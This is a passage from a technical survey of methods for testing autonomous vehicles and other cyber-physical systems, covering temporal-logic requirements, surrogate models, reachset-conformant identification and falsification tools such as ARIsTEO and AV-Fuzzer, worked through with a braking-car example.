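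The relaxed rule may be sensible if the car treats cyclists and pedestrians alike, but they move at different speeds, and a wrong label can lead to a wrong prediction. Forty pixels also covers a short real distance near the camera and a long one far away. The relaxation improved the test result without improving the detector, so an auditor should ask to see the original requirement as well.

Labels also make the robustness number less informative. There is no natural distance between "cyclist" and "pedestrian", as there is between two speeds, so the patent treats comparisons of labels as either true or false. A search can't use the label alone to determine whether the detector is close to making a mistake, although the probability may help.

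Later work extended the language and the software for checking requirements written in it. *Specifying and Evaluating Quality Metrics for Vision-based Perception Systems* used the language to compare SqueezeDet with YOLO, another detector. In *PerceMon*, Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021) built a tool that checks requirements while the perception software runs, and connected it to a driving simulator.

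Hekmatnejad and colleagues then added shapes and positions, calling the result spatio-temporal perception logic. It can express rules such as "objects don't jump from one place to another between images" or "every three-dimensional box contains at least one point measured by the laser scanner". They wrote 15 requirements as formulas and found inconsistencies in KITTI's labels, which a detector trained on those labels may reproduce.

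One of their requirements also shows how easily a reasonable rule becomes too strict. Under this rule, the probability of an object's label must not fall by more than a tenth within two seconds, unless the camera's frame rate drops. Suppose the software gives a car probabilities of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.64 in three successive images. The fall from 0.9 to 0.64 breaks the rule, but 0.7, 0.7 and 0.64 would have passed, so the software fails because it briefly gave the label a higher probability. Hekmatnejad and colleagues relax the rule by applying it only to newly detected objects, which compares 0.64 with the initial 0.7 and lets the sequence pass.

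Formulas in these languages can take longer to check than STL formulas, because a formula about pairs of objects may require checking every pair in every image. Checking can become impractical when the language is unrestricted, so Hekmatnejad and colleagues identify a restricted version that can be checked in polynomial time. Their tool works offline on recordings.

The formulas also depend on the tracking software to recognize the same object from one image to the next. For example, a tracker that gives a cyclist a new identity number in every image would satisfy the rule that an object must keep its label until it disappears, since no identity lasts long enough for its label to change. Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest comparing objects whose boxes overlap instead, but this makes the formulas longer and requires images taken close enough together for the boxes to overlap.

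### Requirements that pass for the wrong reason

A run satisfies a requirement vacuously if it never reaches the situation the requirement covers. A car parked 30 m from the obstacle satisfies "whenever within 10 m, brake within half a second", and its robustness is 20. A car that comes within 10 m can score at most 5.35, because the controller's full deceleration of 7.85 m/s² exceeds the required 2.5 by only that much. A tester who ranked runs by robustness would therefore treat the parked car as better evidence for the brakes than any run in which the car came within 10 m.

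An easy check for this is to count how many runs bring the car within 10 m. Another is to replace the required deceleration with an impossible one, say 100 m/s², and re-evaluate the same runs. Any run that still passes provides no evidence about braking.

Sometimes the formula itself is wrong. "Eventually, if the car is close then it brakes" resembles the original requirement, but a single moment when the car isn't close makes it true, so every run that starts 20 m away passes. "Always, the car is close and braking" has the opposite fault, and every such run fails. A tester can catch both errors by trying the formula on a few runs with obvious verdicts, such as one in which the brakes are disconnected and the car hits the obstacle, and one in which it stops well short. A formula is useless as a test if no run could pass it or no run could fail it.

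A requirement can also be too easy to satisfy because it covers only one kind of error. Quilbeuf and colleagues tested a perception system that estimates the probability of a collision in the next one, two or three seconds. A system that always predicted a collision would have passed if they had required only a high estimate before each collision, so they also required a low estimate when no collision was coming. They could check both because their simulator calculated whether the objects would collide if they kept moving at their current speeds.

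### How well people read the formulas

People who use temporal logic often claim that its formulas are easy to understand. For example, *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) lists easy conversion of STL into natural language as an advantage. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) looked at 25 papers that claimed such formulas were interpretable and found that none had tested the claim on people other than their authors.

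They therefore ran an experiment with 62 adults, some from the general public and some from formal methods research groups. Each participant saw 30 starting positions in a simple game of capture the flag, each with an STL requirement on how the blue team's robots could move. The participant had to decide whether every plan that met the requirement would win the game. If not, they had to say whether the requirement allowed a losing plan or whether no plan could meet it.

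On average, participants got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the requirements in the full set were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants did well on the valid requirements and badly on the ones that allowed the blue team to lose. For a safety reviewer, approving a requirement that permits a crash is a more dangerous mistake than rejecting a valid one.

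People who said they were familiar with formal methods tended to do better, but the correlation was weak (0.28), and only 13 participants were in this group. They were also very confident, and equally so in their right and wrong answers.

Siu and colleagues presented some requirements as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. Participants preferred the text, but their accuracy didn't differ significantly between formats. This suggests that the symbols aren't the main difficulty. To confirm that a requirement is valid, a reader has to consider every possible plan, and Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants stopped after finding one that won.

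LTL formulas are easier to read when the task is smaller. Siu and colleagues describe an earlier study by Greenman and colleagues in which students and researchers judged whether a single run satisfied a formula. Those participants were more accurate, though they also had only two answers to choose from and already had some training. They still misunderstood "eventually" and "until", and sometimes ignored an operator or added one by accident. They made more mistakes translating English into formulas than formulas into English.

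The capture-the-flag result may not carry over to engineers who know their braking system well, because participants were new to the game and a wrong answer cost them only a 67-cent bonus. But engineers' requirements are often much longer than those in the experiment. Siu and colleagues recommend showing reviewers examples of the behaviour a requirement allows, and asking them to choose between several requirements instead of approving one. A computer can also help by searching for a run that meets the requirement but still ends in an accident, the task participants found hardest.

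### From plain language to formulas

Most safety requirements are first written as ordinary sentences, and engineers may not know temporal logic. Hekmatnejad and colleagues point to PyFoReL, a Python-like language for writing perception requirements, and suggest using language models so that people can write requirements in ordinary English. They cite three papers from 2023 that did something similar for STL or LTL.

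A translator has to resolve ambiguities that the writer may not have noticed. For example, "when the car comes within 10 m of the obstacle, it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more within half a second" could mean half a second from when the car first comes within 10 m, or half a second from every moment it spends there. In the run above, the car reaches 2.8 m/s² within half a second of first coming within 10 m, so it passes on the first reading with a margin of 0.3. It fails by 0.5 on the second reading because its braking later weakens.

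Evaluating a translation and a reference formula on a varied set of runs, and looking at the runs where they disagree, is a better test of accuracy than comparing them word by word. "Always not p" and "not eventually p" look different but mean the same thing, while replacing a single "always" with "eventually" can reverse the verdict. When no reference formula exists, the tester can show the engineer a run on which two plausible translations disagree and ask whether it should pass. Asking the engineer to approve the formula is a weaker check, because Siu and colleagues' participants readily accepted invalid ones.

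The same methods can apply to a language-model agent, a program in which a language model chooses actions such as reading files or making payments. The agent's log is a list of events, so a tester could write the rule "no payment until the user approves" in LTL as "(not pay) until approve". Because LTL's "until" requires the approval to happen at some point, an agent that never asks for approval and never pays would violate this formula. The tester can fix this by adding "or always not pay".

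The corrected formula still lets an agent make ten payments after a single approval. To prevent this, the formula has to match each payment with its own earlier approval, which needs the "for every object" phrase from the perception languages. As with object labels, a payment either has an approval or it doesn't, so the robustness number gives a search little help in finding an agent close to breaking the rule.

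## Building a partial model of the system from data

Robustness can guide a search for failures only if the tester has time to run the system many times. *Approximation-Refinement Testing of Compute-Intensive Cyber-Physical Models* (Menghi, Nejati and colleagues, 2019) uses a satellite model that takes about 84 minutes to simulate one day in orbit, so a search that needed a thousand runs would take about eight weeks. Testers can instead search a faster stand-in, called a surrogate model, which they fit to recordings of the real system or of the slow simulator. Fitting a mathematical model to recorded inputs and outputs is called system identification.

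### From recordings to a model

The engineer begins by choosing a model structure, which is a form of equation with some numbers left open. For the braking car, the simplest is

achieved deceleration = b × demanded deceleration

with b unknown. If nobody has a formula from physics, a common general-purpose choice is an ARX model, for example

y(t) = p₁·y(t−1) + p₂·y(t−2) + q·u(t−k) + e(t)

In this equation, y is the output (for example, the achieved deceleration), u is the input (the demand), k is a delay, and e(t) is the part of the output that the other terms don't account for. The numbers to estimate from data are p₁, p₂ and q. Because the output depends on its own recent values, this equation can represent brakes that build up force gradually, which the one-number formula can't.

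The engineer then needs recordings in which the input varies enough to pin the numbers down. Suppose the controller demands 2, 4 and 7.85 m/s² in three stops, and the car achieves 1.1, 1.9 and 3.9 m/s². Least squares picks the b that minimizes the sum of the squared errors:

b = sum of (demanded × achieved) / sum of (demanded²) = 40.4 / 81.6 ≈ 0.50

Next, the model has to predict runs that the engineer kept out of the fitting. It should simulate each run from start to finish, because a fresh measurement at every step would keep errors from building up. If b is wrong by 0.05, the predicted speed is off by only 0.04 m/s after a tenth of a second of full braking, but the predicted stopping distance from 15 m/s is off by about 3 m.

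Whether that is good enough depends on the hazard. If the true b is 0.50 and the engineer reads it as 0.45, the predicted stopping distance at 15 m/s rises from 28.7 m to 31.9 m. The same misreading adds about 0.35 m at 5 m/s and 12.7 m at 30 m/s, so a model that is accurate enough for a car park may be useless for a motorway. The direction of the error also matters, because an engineer who reads 0.55 predicts a stop in 26.1 m and would expect a car that starts 27 m from the obstacle to stop in time, but it would crash.

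Held-out runs can also fail to expose a model's errors. Suppose damaged brakes deliver the deceleration the controller demands, but only up to 3.9 m/s². Gentle stops at 2 or 3 m/s² fit b = 1 perfectly, and so will any number of held-out gentle stops. The model then predicts 14.3 m for an emergency stop that takes about 29 m. Only stops that demand more than 3.9 m/s² reveal the limit, so the engineer has to record some deliberately.

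### Bounds that cover every recorded run

A least-squares fit runs through the middle of the data, so some real stops will be longer than it predicts. For safety, it would be more useful to know the longest stopping distance. In the three stops above, the brakes achieved 0.55, 0.475 and 0.497 of the demand. The narrowest range that covers all three is 0.475 to 0.55, and a car with brakes in that range stops from 15 m/s in 26.1 to 30.2 m.

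*Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (Lützow and Althoff, 2024) does this for much more complicated models. The reachable set of a model is the set of all outputs it could produce at a given time step, allowing for bounded uncertainty in its starting state and inputs. A model is reachset-conformant if its reachable set contains every output the real system could produce, at every time step and for every planned starting state and input sequence. If such a model can't reach a collision, neither can the real system, but the model may allow collisions that could never happen.

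The definition covers all possible runs, but an engineer can check only the recorded ones. A fourth stop with a share of 0.45 would break the range above, and Lützow and Althoff make no mathematical claim about runs outside the data. Not every requirement carries over, either, because reachable sets show the possible values at each moment but not which value follows which. They are enough for "always at least 2 m away", but generally not for "whenever close, brake within half a second".

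How the fitting works depends on what the engineer already knows.

- In the white-box version, the engineer knows the equations and their parameters. A linear program, a standard kind of optimization, finds the smallest uncertainty bounds with which the reachable sets cover every measurement.
- In the gray-box version, some parameters are unknown. Lützow and Althoff's method first chooses parameters that keep the largest prediction errors small, and then fits the bounds. An older approach fits both together, solving the linear program again for each guess at the parameters.
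- In the black-box version, the equations are unknown too. Genetic programming starts from random formulas and repeatedly mutates and recombines the ones that fit best.

They tested these on simulated systems, where they could compare the results with the true model. They counted an attempt as a failure if it produced no conformant model, or one whose sets were over 100 times too large.

| Method | Size of reachable sets (true model = 1) | Failed attempts | Computing time |
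|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 1.00 | 0% | 0.09 s |
| Gray-box, parameters first | 1.02 | 4.0% | 12.6 s |
| Gray-box, both together | 1.49 | 11.5% | 20.7 s |
| Black-box, ordinary genetic programming | 12.68 | 29.6% | 180.8 s |
| Black-box, also penalizing large sets | 6.53 | 0.1% | 219.7 s |

Here, the sets are only slightly larger when the equations are known but the parameters aren't, and several times larger when the equations are unknown. The comparison isn't quite fair to the black-box methods, because Lützow and Althoff tried them only on the two nonlinear systems, while the other rows average over four systems. But the black-box methods also had 1,600 extra test cases to learn from, while the others used only 20 per attempt.

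Some of the learned formulas predicted individual runs well but had enormous reachable sets. A formula might divide by a quantity that stays away from zero in the training runs but can come close to it within the uncertainty bounds. Penalizing large sets during the last five of the 100 generations removed nearly all the failed attempts.

Where uncertainty enters the model also matters. A white-box variant that represented all uncertainty as errors added to the output gave sets 1.88 times too large on average, and for one system they did not cover some validation runs. For the braking car, this would be like giving every predicted stopping distance the same 2 m margin, although uncertainty in b needs a margin that grows with the square of the speed.

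Lützow and Althoff then used recordings from EDGAR, a real automated vehicle. They fitted the bounds to 84 short recordings and checked them on 304 others. The white-box model, which had the wheelbase and two other parameters from the start, covered 98.9% of the new measurements, and the gray-box model covered 93.6%. Making the bounds 20% larger raised coverage to 99.2% and 97.6%, and tripling them raised it to 100% for both models.

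They attribute the need for such a large factor partly to outliers in the measurements. Outliers may be part of the cause, but an outlier can also be the one run in which the car did something unusual, so a tester should look at it before deleting it. The factor of three comes from the validation recordings, so testing it requires another set of recordings. The fitted bounds are already wide for position, allowing measurement errors of up to 2.8 m along one axis. Bounds this wide can also hide errors in the equations of motion, because the fitting only requires the measurements to fall within the bounds.

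### Learning a finite machine and checking it

Black-box checking replaces the equations with a Mealy machine, a finite set of states in which each input produces an output and leads to a next state. For the braking car, a state might combine a speed band and a distance band, the inputs might be "brake" and "don't brake", and the outputs might be "far enough" and "too close". Shijubo, Waga and Suenaga (2021) describe black-box checking as a loop in *Efficient Black-Box Checking via Model Checking with Strengthened Specifications*.

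1. A learning algorithm runs the real system on chosen sequences of inputs and builds a machine that reproduces the results.
2. A model checker, a program that can examine every path through a finite machine, looks for one that violates the requirement.
3. If it finds one, the tester runs the same inputs on the real system. Either the real system also violates the requirement and the search is over, or the result shows a mistake in the machine, and the learning resumes.
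4. If the machine meets the requirement, the tester runs many other inputs on both the machine and the system, looking for a difference. If none turns up, the method declares that the system meets the requirement.

The comparison in step 4 takes many runs, so Shijubo and colleagues first check the machine against stricter requirements. For example, they turn "p or q" into "p and q", or "within 10 seconds" into "within 5 seconds". The machine is more likely to violate these, and if the real system doesn't reproduce a violation, a single run has revealed a mistake in the machine.

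They tried this on a model of a car's automatic transmission, using five requirements and 50 attempts at each. The average time to find a violation fell by 66% for one requirement, from 7.5 to 2.5 minutes, but by only about 5% for two others. The quickest search took 957 runs on average, and the slowest about 19,000. That many runs is practical for a model that runs in a fraction of a second, but not for the satellite model.

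A finite machine also needs a finite list of inputs and outputs. In these tests the throttle was either closed or fully open and the brake was either off or fully on, so the method couldn't have found a failure that happens only at half throttle, however long it ran. It read the outputs once a second, and for one requirement it recorded speed only as up to 75, between 75 and 100, or at least 100.

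A "satisfied" verdict does not prove that the system meets its requirement. Some methods can guarantee the comparison in step 4, but they require the number of states a correct machine would have, which testers usually don't know. The published algorithm also returns "satisfied" if it runs out of time. For the hardest requirement, five of the 50 attempts reached the four-hour limit without finding a violation, although the other 45 showed that the transmission does violate it. An auditor who receives a pass from such a tool should ask whether the search finished or ran out of time.

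### Approximate, test, refine

ARIsTEO, Menghi and colleagues' tool, uses a similar loop but with a fitted equation instead of the finite machine. It runs the slow model once and fits a surrogate to the recording. It then searches the surrogate for a violation, which takes little compute, and reruns any it finds on the slow model. If the violation is real, the search ends. If not, ARIsTEO adds the new recording to its data, refits the surrogate and tries again.

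For the satellite, the single initial run provided about 2.8 million readings, but they all come from one pattern of inputs, the temperatures of four components over one day. If an unusual combination of temperatures triggers a fault, more readings from the same day won't help find it.

The user has to choose the surrogate's structure in advance, ideally from knowledge of the system. Menghi and colleagues compared 35 options on five smaller models and judged each by how often it led to a real violation, not by how accurately it predicted outputs. This suits a search because a surrogate that is inaccurate across most of its range can still guide the search towards failures. The two best options were linear, although the list also included nonlinear structures such as neural networks. Refitting never changes the structure, so more data won't help if a linear surrogate can't represent the behaviour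 that causes a failure.

They then compared ARIsTEO with S-TaLiRo, a tool that searches the original model directly. Averaged over the five models and six search budgets, ARIsTEO found a violation in 48% of its attempts and S-TaLiRo in 24%. (The paper reports this as finding "23.9% more", which is the difference in percentage points.) The average hides a wide spread:

| Model | Attempts in which ARIsTEO found a violation | Attempts in which S-TaLiRo did |
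|---|---|---|
| Automatic transmission | 85–100% | 4–13% |
| Toyota automotive model | 100% | 73–95% |
| Health-care model | 13–40% | 4–21% |
| Smart-home model, version 1 | 0–11% | 2–8% |
| Smart-home model, version 2 | 4–13% | 2–10% |

The surrogate did not help on the smart-home models. Menghi and colleagues point out that these have more outputs and shorter runs than the others, which makes an accurate surrogate harder to build. On the health-care model, S-TaLiRo did better at the largest budget, with 21% against 13%. The comparison somewhat favours ARIsTEO, because Menghi and colleagues had chosen its structure using the same five models.

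The satellite had to keep pointing within 2 degrees of its target for 24 hours. ARIsTEO found violations of this requirement and of two stricter versions in about four hours each. S-TaLiRo found no violations of the stricter versions in the same time, but it had barely started, because each round of its search took 2.3 hours on average. The result shows that a surrogate can make it possible to search a very slow model, but it is weak evidence about which tool would do better if both had much longer to run.

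A linear surrogate also allows a more systematic search. Bak, Bogomolov and colleagues (2024), in *Falsification using Reachability of Surrogate Koopman Models*, fit one by Koopman linearization, which adds functions of the state as extra quantities so that they all evolve roughly linearly. In the braking car example, the crash condition v² > 2·b·7.85·d isn't linear in v and d. Adding v² as a third quantity makes the condition linear, and all three quantities follow linear rules under constant braking. For a linear model, a computer can calculate the whole reachable set and combine it with the STL requirement to look for a violating run.

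The calculation can still be slow. In a follow-up, *Fast Koopman Surrogate Falsification Using Linear Relaxations and Weights*, Bak, Hekal and colleagues (2025) identify the optimization that constructs the violating run as the bottleneck, since its difficulty can grow exponentially with the number of yes-or-no variables. The linear model is also an approximation, so these searches need the same safeguard as ARIsTEO. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes FREAK, a Koopman tool that generates more simulation data and refits its model whenever a predicted failure turns out not to be real.

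### False failures and missed failures

Suppose the real car has b = 0.50 and the surrogate has b = 0.45. The surrogate predicts a crash from 30 m at 15 m/s, but when the tester reruns the scenario on the real car, the car stops after 28.7 m. The prediction is a false failure, and checking it takes one run on the real car.

If the surrogate has b = 0.55 instead, it does not predict the real car's crash from 27 m. The search reruns only the failures that the surrogate predicts, so this crash goes undetected. None of the loops above has a step that reliably exposes such missed failures. Black-box checking comes closest, because it searches for differences between the machine and the system.

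Missed failures may do little harm if the tester only wants one failing run. Both surrogates correctly predict a crash from 20 m, which is enough for an engineer to start fixing the brakes. But a tester who wants the failure region would draw its boundary 2.6 m too close to the obstacle, and one deciding whether to approve the car could approve it because of the surrogate's mistake.

Refitting doesn't correct the imbalance, because each false failure adds data from a place where the surrogate was too pessimistic, and the loop collects no data from places where it is too optimistic. This hardly matters for a model with a single parameter, b, since any hard stop helps to correct it. But a flexible learned model can improve in one region and stay wrong in another.

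The direct remedy is to rerun a random sample of scenarios that the surrogate predicts are safe. By the binomial calculation from the first section, 59 reruns without a failure show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the predicted-safe scenarios fail, and 299 lower the bound to 1%. On the satellite model, 59 reruns would take about three and a half days, and 299 would take about 17. They would show only that the surrogate agrees with the satellite model, and would not test the satellite itself.

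### Looking for failures outside the model

Hardware runs are expensive, so testers have to choose them carefully. *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations* (Parashar, Garg and colleagues, 2024) uses almost all of its runs on scenarios that the simulator predicts to be safe. It tests a robot arm that pushes a T-shaped block into a target area, with at most 20 hardware runs, and a small racing car that follows a curving path, with at most 30.

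Their method starts with exhaustive simulation. For each task, they simulated 900 combinations of conditions, such as the block's starting position or the car's speed, at many levels of random disturbance. They set aside the conditions that led to failure and used part of the budget on the rest. Among these apparently safe conditions, they favoured runs that would take the system through a wide range of states, such as those that move the block a long way, and spread them out so they didn't all test the same thing.

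They then fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates a smooth surface from scattered points, to the simulated failures and the hardware results to predict a risk score for every condition. They did each remaining hardware run in a part of the predicted-safe region far from anything they had already tried, and refitted the model after each one. A failed run reveals a failure that the model had missed, while a successful run gives the tester better grounds for calling that part of the region safe.

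To evaluate the result, they ran 20 new random tests of each system and compared them with the predictions.

| System | Actual result | Predicted correctly from simulation alone | Predicted correctly with hardware runs added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | Failure | 11% | 89% |
| Robot arm | Success | 91% | 82% |
| Racing car | Failure | 36% | 100% |
| Racing car | Success | 100% | 100% |

The arm's simulator ignored the limits of the arm's reach, and the car's ignored sideways slip, which becomes significant at high speed. Adding random disturbances to the simulation hadn't compensated for either omission. This is unsurprising, since leaving out a limit on reach causes a systematic error rather than a random one.

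The percentages for the arm are based on only 20 tests. They correspond to nine failures and 11 successes, so the method caught eight of the nine failures, while simulation alone caught one. The drop from 91% to 82% comes from one extra false alarm. With so few failures, the true detection rate could be only slightly above one half. Parashar and colleagues didn't report how well a predictor trained only on the hardware runs would have done, so we can't tell how much the simulations contributed.

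Still, I expect the numbers to carry over less well than the basic idea, which is that a tester who suspects a model is too optimistic should test where it predicts success.

### When a simulator counts as evidence

The racing car's simulator matches the real car quite well at low speed and badly at high speed, and nobody knew beforehand at what speed the match would worsen. A simulator can therefore be credible for one purpose and not for another. A tester who relies on one has to state the speeds, road surfaces and manoeuvres for which someone has compared it with reality.

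The comparison should use the quantities in the safety requirement. For the braking car, this means replaying recorded stops in the simulator and comparing the smallest distance to the obstacle, or the robustness of the whole run. Close agreement matters most near the boundary between passing and failing. An error of 1 m can reverse the verdict on a car that stops 0.5 m from the obstacle, but not on one that stops 20 m away.

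Overall accuracy can hide missed failures. The predictor trained only on simulations of the robot arm was right in 11 of 20 tests, but it caught only one of the nine failures. If only 1% of tests end in failure, a simulator that never predicts one is right 99% of the time. Testers should report false failures and missed failures separately.

Regulators face the same problem, because the UN regulation of June 2026 lets manufacturers use simulation as one kind of evidence. Earlier UN guidelines, the New Assessment/Test Method for Automated Driving, set out five properties for judging a simulation toolchain. The braking car example shows what each property could involve.

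| Property | A question about the braking simulator |
|---|---|
| Capability | Can it represent brakes that fade or pull to one side? |
| Accuracy | How far are its stopping distances from measured ones? |
| Correctness | Are its code and input data free of mistakes, such as a wrong unit? |
| Usability | Do the people running it have the training to set it up properly? |
| Fitness for purpose | Does it cover the speeds and weather in the operational design domain? |

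Fitting a model and testing it on held-out runs directly establishes only its accuracy. A simulator could reproduce every dry-road stop to within 10 cm and still be unfit for testing a car that will drive in the rain.

ISO 21448, the international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, like the late braking in the STPA example. It classifies scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or harmless, and it requires manufacturers to address both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. Simulation suits known scenarios because engineers can vary them thousands of times. It can also reveal unexpected combinations, like the WATonoBus deadlock, but hazards that involve something missing from the simulator need tests on real roads and vehicles.

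## Searching forward for failures with heuristics and requirements

A forward search starts from a scenario and runs the system to see how the scenario ends. Most falsification tools do this in a loop. They generate a scenario, simulate it, score the run and use the score to generate a better one, until they find a failure or reach their simulation limit.

Suppose the braking car starts 40 m from the obstacle and must always stay at least 2 m away. The search can vary the speed and the share of braking power. A simple rule is to change one of them at random and keep the change if it lowers the robustness, the margin by which the run meets the requirement.

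| Proposal | Speed (m/s) | Braking share | Closest distance (m) | Robustness | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.0 | 33.6 | 31.6 | Start here |
| 2 | 15 | 1.0 | 25.7 | 23.7 | Keep |
| 3 | 15 | 0.5 | 11.3 | 9.3 | Keep |
| 4 | 12 | 0.5 | 21.7 | 19.7 | Go back to 3 |
| 5 | 18 | 0.5 | 0 | −2.0 | Crash |

If each run had been scored only as pass or fail, all four would have passed, and the search would have had no basis for ranking the third above the first.

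This rule gets stuck if every small change raises the score but a failure exists elsewhere. Simulated annealing, a common alternative, sometimes accepts a worse proposal, but less often as the search goes on. Testers can also use what they know about the system to improve the scoring, the choice of the next proposal, the scenarios or the choice of simulator.

### Knowledge in the score

A car 20 m from an obstacle is in much more danger at 15 m/s than at 5 m/s, so distance alone doesn't measure the danger. *AV-FUZZER* instead uses a score called safety potential, which is the distance a vehicle can travel without hitting anything minus the distance it needs to stop. If the car brakes at 7.85 m/s², its safety potential is 5.7 m at 15 m/s and 18.4 m at 5 m/s.

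The experiments ran Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, in a simulator. The search controls the surrounding vehicles, which can change speed, follow their lane or switch lanes. It measures safety potential four times a second and scores each scenario by the lowest value during the run. A genetic algorithm keeps a set of scenarios, swaps vehicles between them, changes some manoeuvres at random and favours the scenarios that bring Apollo closest to an accident. When it finds a near miss, it pauses to try variations of that scenario.

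AV-Fuzzer was compared with random manoeuvres and with adaptive stress testing, which uses reinforcement learning to look for likely failures. Each method ran for ten hours on a simulated motorway and ten in a simulated city. A simulation took 3.6 minutes on average, so each method had time for about 330 simulations in total.

| Method | Violations on the motorway | Violations in the city | Types of violation found in 200 hours |
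|---|---|---|---|
| AV-Fuzzer | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Random | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In one type of failure, another car overtakes Apollo, cuts in closely and slows down. Apollo detects the car early but doesn't predict that it will cut in, and hits it from behind. Pony.ai reported a similar accident with a Tesla in Fremont, California, so this failure isn't specific to the simulator.

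The totals are small, and Li and colleagues give only one per method and road, so luck may explain part of the gap. The comparison also replaces the whole search engine at once, which makes it hard to tell how much the knowledge of stopping distances contributed. They do say that the variations around near misses changed the average time to a violation by a factor of 1.8. (The printed sentence has removing this step *shorten* the time, but the context requires the opposite.)

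Engineers can also write a score for a specific requirement. *Search-based Software Testing Driven by Automatically Generated and Manually Defined Fitness Functions* (Formica, 2022) presents ATheNA, a tool that combines an engineer's score with one computed from the requirement. If the requirement is that a car must stay below a certain speed, the engineer's score might reward full throttle and no braking. Formica reports that ATheNA generated more failure-revealing tests than existing tools, with no statistically significant difference in running time. Its competition results, described below, are weaker.

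### Following the gradient

A tester who knows the equations can calculate which change lowers the score fastest. For the braking car, as long as it stops in time,

robustness = d − v²/(2 · b · 7.85) − 2

At the third proposal, the margin is 9.3 m. Each extra 1 m/s of speed lowers it by about 3.8 m, and each percentage point of lost braking lowers it by about 0.6 m. Increasing the speed by about 2.4 m/s should therefore use up the margin. At 17.5 m/s the car stops 1.0 m from the obstacle, so this one step is enough to break the rule.

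*Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component* (Yaghoubi and Fainekos, 2018) applies this idea to systems with a neural network in the control loop. Its method calculates how a small change in the input would affect how well the system meets the requirement, taking into account the whole loop, including the physics. This matters because a change that greatly alters the network's output may hardly affect a car's path.

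A gradient leads only to the nearest low point, and it gives no direction where the score is flat. Yaghoubi and Fainekos therefore combine gradients with random search, and report that the combination outperforms simulated annealing. The survey *Analyzing Cyber-Physical Systems from the Perspective of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that their case studies lack comparisons with other black-box methods, white-box methods and an earlier gray-box approach by Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia. The competition results below suggest that simulated annealing is fairly easy to outperform.

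Researchers disagree about which part of the system a gray-box tester should know. *Synthesis-guided Adversarial Scenario Generation for Gray-box Feedback Control Systems with Sensing Imperfections* (2021) assumes that the tester knows the physical system but not the controller, like someone who has the car's stopping formula but not its software. It contrasts this with work in which the whole system is unknown and the search builds a local linear model as it goes. For the braking car, the search could simulate speeds of 15 m/s and 15.1 m/s and estimate the slope from the difference. This needs no equations, but it takes extra runs for every quantity the search can vary.

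### Generating the scenarios from a model

The searches so far adjust numbers within a predefined situation. Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta generate the situations too in *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework*. They write a simplified model of a motorway, with lanes and surrounding vehicles that can change lane. To get a scenario in which one car cuts in and another then brakes, the software uses a model checker to try to prove that this sequence can never happen. The counterexample is a sequence of events in which it does happen.

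The software repeats this for every combination in a coverage list, which focuses on what the surrounding vehicles do. It then picks exact values and runs each scenario in CARLA, a driving simulator, with AI driving agents shared by other researchers. The simulated vehicles may not follow the plan, so a monitor checks two things about each run.

| | The run meets the requirement | The run violates it |
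|---|---|---|
| **The planned scenario happened** | A relevant pass | A relevant failure |
| **Something else happened** | A pass that shouldn't count towards coverage; the model may need revision | A failure in an unplanned situation; the model may be too imprecise |

Without the first check, a test of how the agent responds to a car cutting in could pass because no car cut in. The method also doesn't need an accurate model of the driving agent, since the monitor evaluates what the agent did in CARLA. But complete coverage means only that the tests included every combination in the model.

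Even with the right situations, most choices of speed and distance make poor tests. At 15 m/s, no controller can stop the braking car within 10 m and almost any controller can stop it within 100 m, so we learn little about its controller from either test. A crash from 15 m is much more informative.

Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, calculate such borderline cases for driving along a road, merging and crossing a junction. They base the calculations on the traffic rules and the vehicles' braking and acceleration abilities. They choose only starting conditions from which at least one safe course of action exists, so if the car crashes, its autopilot could have avoided it.

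Tests with this method on four open autopilots (Apollo, Autoware and those that come with the CARLA and LGSVL simulators) revealed accidents, software failures and traffic violations. Most of the accidents happened because the autopilot overestimated what the vehicle could do when it switched from approaching carefully to trying to cross. Some autopilots were also so cautious that they could cause congestion.

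Li, Sifakis and colleagues argue that success in the most critical cases implies success in easier ones, so a tester can skip the easier ones. This is true of the braking car, but it requires an autopilot that behaves consistently. In one of the AV-Fuzzer crashes, Apollo tried to pass two slow vehicles and kept following a long, curved path between lanes after they sped up. With less room, it might have stayed behind them. A tester could check the assumption by running a few randomly chosen easier cases.

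### Starting in a cheap simulator

In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) look for a failure in a crude simulator and then adapt it to an accurate one. Replaying the crash unchanged often isn't enough, because small differences between the simulators can turn it into a near miss.

The method works backwards along the original crash. It starts the accurate simulator ten steps before the end, when the car and the pedestrian are already close, and trains a neural network to choose disturbances that cause a collision from there. Each time it finds one, it starts four steps earlier, until it can cause a crash from the beginning. Each stage is fairly easy because the network has already learned to cause a crash from the later starting point. If the method has to move back five times in a row without finding a failure,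 it rejects the original crash as a product of the crude simulator.

The tests used a simple driving model approaching a pedestrian crossing at 11.2 m/s. The baseline ran the same kind of reinforcement learning directly in the accurate simulator.

| What the crude simulator got wrong | Crude steps | Accurate steps, adapting the crash | Accurate steps, searching directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer time steps | 25,600 | 19,760 | 44,800 |
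| Rounded numbers | 57,200 | 13,320 | 46,800 |
| No filtering of noisy measurements | 112,000 | 18,600 | 44,800 |
| A much simpler perception system | 100,000 | 6,330 | 135,000 |

The saving depends on how much less computation a crude step takes than an accurate one. In the third row, the method uses 112,000 crude steps to save 26,200 accurate ones, so it reduces total computation only if an accurate step takes more than about four times as much as a crude one. In the first three cases, Koren and colleagues also tried starting with the network they had trained in the crude simulator. This reduced the accurate steps further, to as few as 2,750, but in other trials it found no failure. They recommend trying this first and starting afresh if it finds none.

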